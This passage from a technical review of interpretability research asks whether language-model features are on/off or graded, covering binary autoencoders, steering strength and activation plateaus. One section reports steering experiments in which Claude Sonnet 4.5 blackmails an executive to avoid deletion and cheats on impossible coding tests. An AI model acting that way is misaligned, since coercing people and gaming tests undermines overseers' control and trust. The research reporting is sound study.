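| 100 codes per MLP layer | 3.03 | 42.5% |
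| 16 groups of 64 codes per MLP layer | 2.57 | 48.5% |
| 160 million parameters, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.8% |

The bottleneck of eight codes per attention head reduced performance about as much as replacing the model with one less than half its size. Using more codes recovered much of that performance. For a smaller model trained on children's stories, a version with 100 codes per MLP layer performed as well as the fine-tuned original.

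A language model can therefore learn to work with on/off codes at many points, but this doesn't show that the original model used on/off features. Performance was significantly worse in preliminary experiments that kept the language model fixed and trained only the codebooks. It is also unclear why using more codes helps, because the additional codes might represent more features or finer differences in feature strength.

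### Binary sparse coding

Quirke and colleagues kept the language model fixed and made the latents binary. They trained SAEs and transcoders on SmolLM2 models with 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a layer component's output from its input. Most of their results come from skip-transcoders, which add a direct linear connection from input to output.

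The encoder first kept the k largest read-offs and then replaced every positive value with 1. This step has zero slope almost everywhere, so training used the slope of a smooth sigmoid instead. Each run used 10 billion tokens unless stated otherwise, and the researchers trained three copies of each design for the smaller model. They also tried GroupMax, which divides the latents into k groups and turns on the one with the largest read-off in each group. GroupMax reduced the reconstruction error.

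Binary latents explained less of the variance in the model's activations than continuous ones, and substituting their reconstructions for the original activations raised the language model's prediction loss more. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if each feature has only one binary latent, because that latent has the same size whenever it is active. The best fixed size is the feature's average strength, which leaves 25% of the squared strength unexplained for a uniform distribution and 50% for an exponential one.

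To measure interpretability, the researchers sampled 100 latents from each of four layers. Llama 3.1 wrote an explanation of each latent from 40 example texts and then classified 50 texts that activated the latent and 50 that didn't. The score was F₁, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the smaller model, binary transcoders matched or outperformed continuous ones on fuzzing at every layer and value of k.

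These averages counted every latent equally, regardless of how often it fired. Binarisation had produced more latents that fired very often, and these were hard to interpret. In layer 9, the most frequent binary latent fired on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous latent fired on more than 10%. When the researchers weighted the scores by how often each latent fired, the binary transcoders' advantage disappeared, and the continuous ones often scored slightly better.

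Weighting makes a large difference because firing rates vary widely. A latent that fires on half of all tokens produces as many activations as 5,000 latents that each fire on one token in 10,000. If 32 latents are active per token, 20 latents that each fire on half of all tokens account for 31% of activations, even in a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents.

The unweighted score is relevant to someone who wants to understand a latent picked from the dictionary, while the weighted score is more relevant to someone who wants to understand the latents active on a given text. One experiment supports using the weighted score to judge the dictionary as a whole. Quirke and colleagues sorted binary latents by interpretability into groups with about the same number of firings, then removed one group at a time. Removing each group affected the language model's loss equally, except for two highly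 interpretable groups. Most of the less interpretable latents therefore mattered about as much per firing as the more interpretable ones.

Neither score accounts for activation strength. A continuous latent's weakest activations count as much as its strongest, although they contribute much less to the reconstruction. Binary latents have no weak activations to lower their scores. Weighting each answer by activation strength, as Lindsey and colleagues did in their contrastive evaluation, would probably help continuous latents in this comparison.

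A run with the larger model showed no reversal. The following table gives its average F₁ scores over four layers.

| Test | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Because this was a single run, it doesn't overturn the results for the smaller model, but it makes the reversal less certain. The baseline score is 0.67, which a judge would get by always answering "active" when half the texts are activating. The continuous latents in the last two rows score the same. One binary latent got a perfect score even though it didn't fire on some instances of the words it was supposed to represent, "search" and its variants. The score didn't reflect these failures because the test used random negative examples.

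Quirke and colleagues also tested how well small numbers of latents could identify concepts in text. They write that binary transcoders did worse than continuous ones before fine-tuning and better after it. However, their table shows binary transcoders ahead in three of four layers and behind in the first layer, both before and after fine-tuning.

They suspect that the frequent latents carry information that would otherwise be in weak activations, which would mean that some mixing of meanings can't be removed. They say they can't prove this, and they don't recommend binary latents for most purposes. One could test their explanation by checking whether the frequent binary latents predict the strengths of latents in a continuous dictionary. They suggest combining the two kinds of latents in future work, because some concepts are naturally discrete and others continuous.

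### A binary autoencoder trained on entropy

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a different training method to avoid very frequent latents. The encoder turns a latent on whenever its read-off is at least zero, with no limit on how many are on at once. Training penalises the reconstruction error, any correlation between latents, and an estimate of the latents' entropy (the number of bits needed to describe their values) over a batch of tokens.

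They compared this autoencoder with several SAE designs on Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The number of latents was always four times the width of the layer. To score interpretability, a language model tried to describe what the tokens activating a latent had in common, then judged whether new tokens fitted the description. The following table compares the binary autoencoder with a TopK SAE, using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and listing the binary result first.

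| Layer | Reconstruction loss | Active latents | Latents with a non-zero score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B model, layer 5 | 0.004 / 0.002 | 3,012 / 3,531 | 2,249 / 2,614 | 0.42 / 0.44 |
| 1B model, layer 9 | 0.006 / 0.004 | 4,675 / 3,179 | 3,370 / 2,389 | 0.37 / 0.45 |
| 1B model, layer 11 | 0.010 / 0.008 | 5,464 / 3,417 | 3,882 / 2,540 | 0.36 / 0.44 |
| 1B model, layer 14 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 6,120 / 2,702 | 3,963 / 1,900 | 0.32 / 0.39 |
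| 3B model, layer 20 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 9,308 / 3,234 | 5,956 / 2,286 | 0.31 / 0.40 |

The binary autoencoder had more active and more interpretable latents in four of the five layers, but its average score was lower in all five. Cho and colleagues attribute the lower scores to complex features that are hard to describe. The binary autoencoder's reconstruction loss was higher than the TopK SAE's in every layer, and in layer 14 it was 0.04, against 0.00003 for an ordinary ReLU SAE. Cho and colleagues nevertheless see no significant difference in reconstruction loss between the binary autoencoder and the other designs.

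A separate compression test shows more clearly how much is missing. In layer 11, the reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the original activation vectors. Cosine similarity ignores length, so even if each reconstruction were scaled optimally, about a third of the original vectors' squared length would remain unexplained.

Cho and colleagues report that their autoencoder has no very frequent latents, unlike the binary transcoders of Quirke and colleagues. The two results may not be comparable, because Cho and colleagues rank activations for interpretation by how far a latent's value is from its average. By this measure, a latent that is on for 95% of tokens has its highest activation on the 5% where it is off, so the measure can hide latents that are on most of the time.

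### How binary latents can encode strength

Even a binary dictionary with perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that a model's features are boolean, because several binary latents can together represent the strength of one feature. The following table shows three ways to represent seven levels above zero.

| Method | Latents needed | Average number on, if levels are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for each level | 7 | 1 |
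| One latent for each threshold ("at least level 1", "at least level 2", and so on) | 7 | 4 |
| Binary digits with sizes 1, 2 and 4 | 3 | 1.7 |

With uniform strengths, seven well-placed levels would reduce the error from rounding to about 0.5% of the squared strength.

The methods a dictionary can use depend on its encoder. If each latent turns on when a read-off crosses a threshold, C latents reading the same direction can distinguish only C + 1 ranges. They can implement the second method but not the third, in which the latent for the smallest binary digit would have to turn on and off repeatedly as strength increases. GroupMax can implement the first method because latents in the same group can read a direction with different slopes and biases, so that each has the largest read-off in a different range.

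Cho and colleagues expect their autoencoder to split continuous attributes, such as colour values, into several binary latents. They tested a version that combines groups of C binary values into one number before decoding. In layer 11, raising C from 1 to 4 reduced the reconstruction loss from 0.0110 to 0.0066 and the number of active latents from 5,464 to 2,841. Three quarters of the reduction in loss came from raising C from 1 to 2.

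They interpret the lower count as binary latents merging back into continuous features. The experiment doesn't isolate that effect. They kept the number of decoded latents the same, so the four-bit version had four times as many encoder directions as the one-bit version, which could also have reduced the loss. A more direct test would check whether binary latents with similar decoder directions turn on together, and whether the number that are on increases with the strength of a continuous latent.

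The number of active binary latents in the 1B model also doubled between layers 5 and 14. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that continuous features are more common in later layers, since they describe the number of SAE latents as constant. That was roughly true of the ReLU and TopK versions, but the gated SAE's active latents rose from 17 to 2,948 over the same layers, and the transcoder's from 335 to 3,401. The increase in binary latents may therefore have little to do with their being binary.

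Encoding a feature's strength in several latents wouldn't fully explain why some of the latents that Quirke and colleagues found are active so often. A latent that represents one range of a feature's strength can't be active more often than the feature itself. If latents that are active on half of all tokens do encode strength, each must combine information about many features.

### Graded latents from boolean features

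A graded latent can also come from boolean features. The simplest example is two features merged into one latent with values of 0.71 and 1.41. If more features merge, the latent has more levels and its distribution looks more continuous.

The training objective and the size of the dictionary influence whether an SAE merges or splits features. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two boolean features, A and B, that sometimes occur together. An SAE can represent them with two latents, or with three that stand for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three latents reconstruct the activations just as well, and fewer are active on average, so a sparsity penalty favours them. An SAE with room for only one latent might instead merge A and B into a single graded latent.

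The sparsity penalty and activation function also alter the distribution, because an L1 penalty shrinks strengths and a JumpReLU leaves a gap above zero. Randomness in training also affects which latents an SAE learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. Latents shared by several SAEs were easier to interpret on average, but many found in only one SAE also scored highly for interpretability. An interpretable latent that another training run doesn't reproduce is weak evidence about the strength of a feature in the model.

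Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues that gives even more reason for caution. SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score therefore doesn't show that a latent's direction matches a feature of the model. Without that match, the latent's range of activations may differ greatly from the feature's range of strengths.

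## Whether language models use a feature's strength

A feature's strength can vary without affecting anything the model does. Suppose a layer reads a feature through a steep ramp that outputs 1 for every strength above 0.3. If the strength varies between 0.4 and 1 from text to text, a sparse autoencoder will record a graded latent and a probe will measure the strength accurately, but the rest of the network will respond the same way every time. Hänni and colleagues extend their warning about probes to sparse autoencoders, which may find features that the model doesn't use.

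To test whether a model uses a feature's strength, one has to change the strength while keeping the feature present. If feature i has strength s on some input, the intervention replaces the activation vector a with

a + (t − s)φᵢ,

where t is another strength that the feature takes on natural text. One then compares the outputs for several values of t with the output for t = 0. Suppose the log-probability of some next word is −6 without the feature, −2 at the feature's weakest natural strength and −1.9 at its strongest. Presence then accounts for almost the whole effect. If the three values were −6, −5 and −2, most of the effect would depend on strength.

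### Replacing strengths with a constant

Researchers could apply this test to all latents at once. They would replace each non-zero activation with its latent's average non-zero value, pass the reconstruction to the rest of the model and measure the next-token prediction loss. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a test with a fixed autoencoder and an unmodified language model.

The experiments with codebooks and binary latents come close to testing whether language models use a feature's strength, but they changed more than strength. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned the language model, and Quirke and colleagues trained new dictionaries, which also changed the set of active latents. Cho and colleagues judge information loss by reconstruction loss, which compares activations and doesn't measure how much the model's predictions worsen.

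A rise in loss would be hard to interpret without a comparison. For uniform strengths, the constant causes the 25% squared error calculated earlier. Switching off a random quarter of the active latents causes the same squared error, but changes which features are present. If the model used only presence, the constant would raise the loss much less than switching latents off. A second comparison would shuffle each latent's strengths among the tokens on which it is active. This keeps their natural distribution but causes twice the squared error of the constant. Rounding strengths to two, four or eight levels would then show how finely the model distinguishes them.

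### Steering at different strengths

Steering experiments vary strength, usually for one direction at a time. The researcher adds a multiple α of a direction v to the model's activations and observes how the output changes. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) defines v as the difference between the average activation on texts that express a concept and the average on other texts.

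They first analysed a simplified model with no layers between the steered activations and the output scores (logits) of the possible next tokens. Each logit therefore changes in proportion to α. The probability of token z becomes proportional to

p(z) · exp(α M(z)),

where p(z) is its original probability and M(z) measures how much likelier the token is after texts with the concept than after the others. The following table shows the result for three tokens with illustrative values of M.

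| α | M = 0 | M = 1 | M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 6% | 94% |

The middle token becomes more likely and then less likely, because a token gains probability only while its M is above the current average. The last token follows an S-shaped curve that looks like a switch. Both shapes arise in a model that uses strength in exact proportion, so neither is evidence of an on/off feature. Logits or log-odds are better than probabilities for testing this.

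Taimeskhanov and colleagues found these shapes in eleven language models. To measure how often a concept such as joy or depression appeared, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and used another model to label them. The curves were mostly S-shaped. Some had other shapes, partly because certain strengths made punctuation the most likely next token, which led to degenerate text.

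At very large strengths the output stops changing, because the normalisation step before the output removes the activation vector's length. Once αv is much longer than the rest of the activation vector, only the direction of v matters and the prompt has no influence. This would happen whatever the network does with the feature at ordinary strengths. By definition, α = 1 corresponds to the average difference between texts with the concept and the comparison texts, but the researchers chose which tokens to plot by their probabilities at α = 200.

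### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied what makes a representation stronger and what happens when they strengthen it. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. To get each emotion's vector, they subtracted the average activation over all emotions from the average for that emotion, and also removed directions that varied strongly in emotionally neutral text.

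In one experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues gave a model prompts in which a user reports having taken Tylenol for back pain. The prompts were nearly identical except for the number of milligrams, which ranged from safe to dangerous. The emotion vectors' activations, measured just before the model's reply, varied with the dose. The researchers conclude that the vectors track the meaning of the prompt rather than its wording.

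This correlation is good evidence that a representation can depend on a quantity, but it doesn't show that the reply depends on how active the vectors are. It is also unclear whether the activation measures how severe the danger is or how certain it is, since a higher dose increases both. To test whether the activation affects the reply, one could keep a dangerous dose in the prompt, set the relevant activation to its value for a mild overdose, and check whether the advice becomes less urgent.

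The causal evidence comes from steering in other scenarios. In one, the model learns that an executive who could stop its deletion is having an affair, and it may blackmail the executive. In another, it is asked to write code that passes impossible tests, and it may cheat. The table below gives some of the results. Steering strengths are given as fractions of the average length of the activation vectors at that layer.

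| Behaviour | Vector | Strength | Steered against | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Desperate | 0.05 | 0% | 72% |
| Blackmail | Calm | 0.05 | 66% | 0% |
| Cheating on tests | Desperate | 0.1 | about 5% | about 70% |
| Cheating on tests | Calm | up to 0.1 | about 65% | about 10% |

Normalisation is unlikely to explain much here. Adding a perpendicular vector a tenth as long as the activation vector makes the total only 0.5% longer, so rescaling hardly weakens the intervention in that layer. But a smoothly rising cheating rate doesn't prove that the model uses strength smoothly, because the rate would also rise gradually if each run switched sharply from honest work to cheating at a different strength.

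The results for anger are more informative because different strengths produced different behaviour. Blackmail was most frequent at a steering strength of about 0.025 and rarer above that. At 0.1 the model told the whole company about the affair, which gave away its leverage. A single on/off feature can't produce this pattern, because behaviour differed across at least three levels of anger. Several on/off features with different thresholds along the same direction could produce it, and so could damage to other features at high strength. Sofroniew and colleagues also observed that visible agitation, such as capital letters and interrupted sentences, generally increased with the strength of steering against calm.

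The steering strengths are relative to the length of the whole vector, not to the range of the emotion's own activations on text, so it is hard to say how natural they are. Steering also usually turns on an absent feature as well as changing its strength. Varying an already active feature within its natural range would separate these two effects.

### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

Another kind of experiment measures how far a real activation vector can be moved before the output changes. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, did this in GPT-2 small, on passages of ten tokens. They changed the last token's activation vector near the start of the network and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Rotating a real activation vector towards a random one, with its length held constant, had almost no effect up to about 40°. When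 they started from a random vector drawn from a distribution with a realistic mean and covariance, the output changed immediately. They use "plateau" for the region around a real activation vector where the output barely changes.

After a 40° rotation, the new vector contains only 77% of the old one (the cosine of 40°), so every active feature loses 23% of its strength unless the added direction restores some of it. The output evidently doesn't depend much on such a shared reduction. However, the reduction doesn't change the ratios between strengths, and a network could use those ratios.

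Part of the flatness comes from the measure, KL divergence, which grows with the square of a small change in the logits, so its curve starts out flat even in a linear network. That can't be the whole explanation, because the curves for random starting points rose immediately and the plateaus also appeared in the distance between late-layer activations.

### From plateaus to discrete features

The theoretical case for discrete features starts from the rounding layer of Hänni and colleagues, which pushes values back to 0 or 1 to keep errors from growing. A random perturbation slightly changes thousands of features. If the network rounds these changes away, the output stays constant until some feature crosses a threshold. Hänni and colleagues cite the GPT-2 plateaus as weak evidence for such error correction.

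Error correction doesn't require discrete features, though. A ReLU with a negative bias also suppresses small disturbances to inactive features, while passing on the strengths of active ones. The following table compares the possible mechanisms by how they respond to a small change in one feature.

| Mechanism | Feature is inactive | Feature is active |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Output changes | Output changes |
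| Threshold that preserves strength | No change | Output changes |
| Rounding to 0 or 1 | No change | No change |

Only the last column separates graded from boolean features. Since nearly all features are inactive on any one input, random perturbations mostly test the middle column. Heimersheim and Mendel say in a footnote that their explanation includes inactive features turning on but leaves out the slight weakening of active ones.

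They also reported that moving towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving in a random direction, as expected if real differences are concentrated in fewer features. This result has held up less well. Lee (2024) explains that the comparison was flawed because the directions involved subtracting the starting activation, and in September 2024 Heimersheim added a note that this flaw might explain much of the difference. Using a better baseline, Lee and Heimersheim found in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that the effect of autoencoder directions depends on the autoencoder, with sparser ones giving directions that influence the output more.

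### Stable regions in larger models

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, repeated the search for plateaus, which they call stable regions, in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They moved in a straight line between two prompts' activation vectors after the first layer. For prompts ending in "the street was very" and "the street was in", the smallest model's output stayed close to its output for the first prompt, then jumped, then stayed close to its output for the second. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at an almost constant rate.

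On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models. Models with random weights had almost straight curves. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

Moving from one region to another changes many features at once, and often changes the most likely next word. A sharp jump may therefore come from the model switching predictions rather than rounding individual features. The steady change between "mist" and "dust" also suggests that small differences within a region can change the output proportionally.

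### Other explanations for plateaus

Normalisation alone is not enough to produce the plateaus, because the untrained models had the same normalisation steps and almost no plateaus. It can still sharpen a jump when the path is a straight line. Halfway between two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the vector is 71% as long as at either end, and its direction changes twice as fast.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, examined where the plateaus arise in GPT-2 Large. They found nearly the same curves in a version of the model without LayerNorm, its normalisation step. That version was fine-tuned from the original, so other parts of the network could have taken over LayerNorm's role. Holding the outputs of the MLP blocks (the layers of ordinary neurons) constant along the path removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect.

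The plateaus also flattened and the boundaries steepened gradually from layer to layer. If each of 35 layers multiplied differences by 1.1 near a boundary and by 0.9 elsewhere, differences near the boundary would grow 28-fold and the others would shrink to about 2.5% of their original size. A plateau measured across the whole network can therefore come from mild saturation in many layers, without sharp rounding in any of them. An intermediate layer might still use differences in strength that have little effect in the final layers.

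Networks might correct whole activation vectors instead of separate features. Real activations may lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and later layers may pull nearby points back to it. Natural changes in a feature's strength would stay on the surface, so this correction could preserve them. Consistent with this idea, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from autoencoder latents and found no plateaus around them like those around real activations. If the network rounded each feature separately and the latents matched its features, the artificial activations should have had plateaus too. However, the latents may not match the features well enough.

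### Feature directions in newer models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether plateaus depend on particular directions. If a network corrects errors feature by feature, a change concentrated on one feature should break through sooner than an equally large change split between two. They modelled the response as a function of

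w₁|x₁|ᵖ + w₂|x₂|ᵖ,

where x₁ and x₂ are the changes along two perpendicular directions and the weights allow for different sensitivities. For p = 2 and equal weights, only the total size of the change matters. As p grows, each direction acts more as if it had a threshold of its own. An even mixture then has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a change along one direction to have the same effect.

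They perturbed the activations in an early layer for 30 short texts and measured the effect near the end of the network. The table gives the average exponents for Gemma-2-9B and the extra size that each implies for an even mixture.

| Directions | Mean p | Extra size for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 6% |
| Autoencoder latents | 2.28 | 4% |
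| Directions optimised for a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 3% |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 0.5% |
| Fully independent thresholds | Infinite | 41% |

The matched-prompt directions also had average exponents above 2 in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families, with up to 9 billion parameters. The effect is consistent but small, possibly because the candidate directions only approximate the true features. In a toy denoising network with known boolean features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. A high exponent isn't enough to identify a feature, because in preliminary experiments, searching for directions with high exponents turned up some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

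The exponent also doesn't show how the output depends on a feature's strength once the feature is active. The same p fits a response that levels off after the threshold and one that keeps growing, because the formula allows any function of the sum. The texts were generic, so most of the tested concepts were presumably absent from them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could adapt their method by starting from texts in which a concept is already present at different strengths, then strengthening and weakening it. A plateau around a single strength would favour boolean features, several separate plateaus would favour a few discrete levels, and a response that changes steadily with strength would favour graded features.
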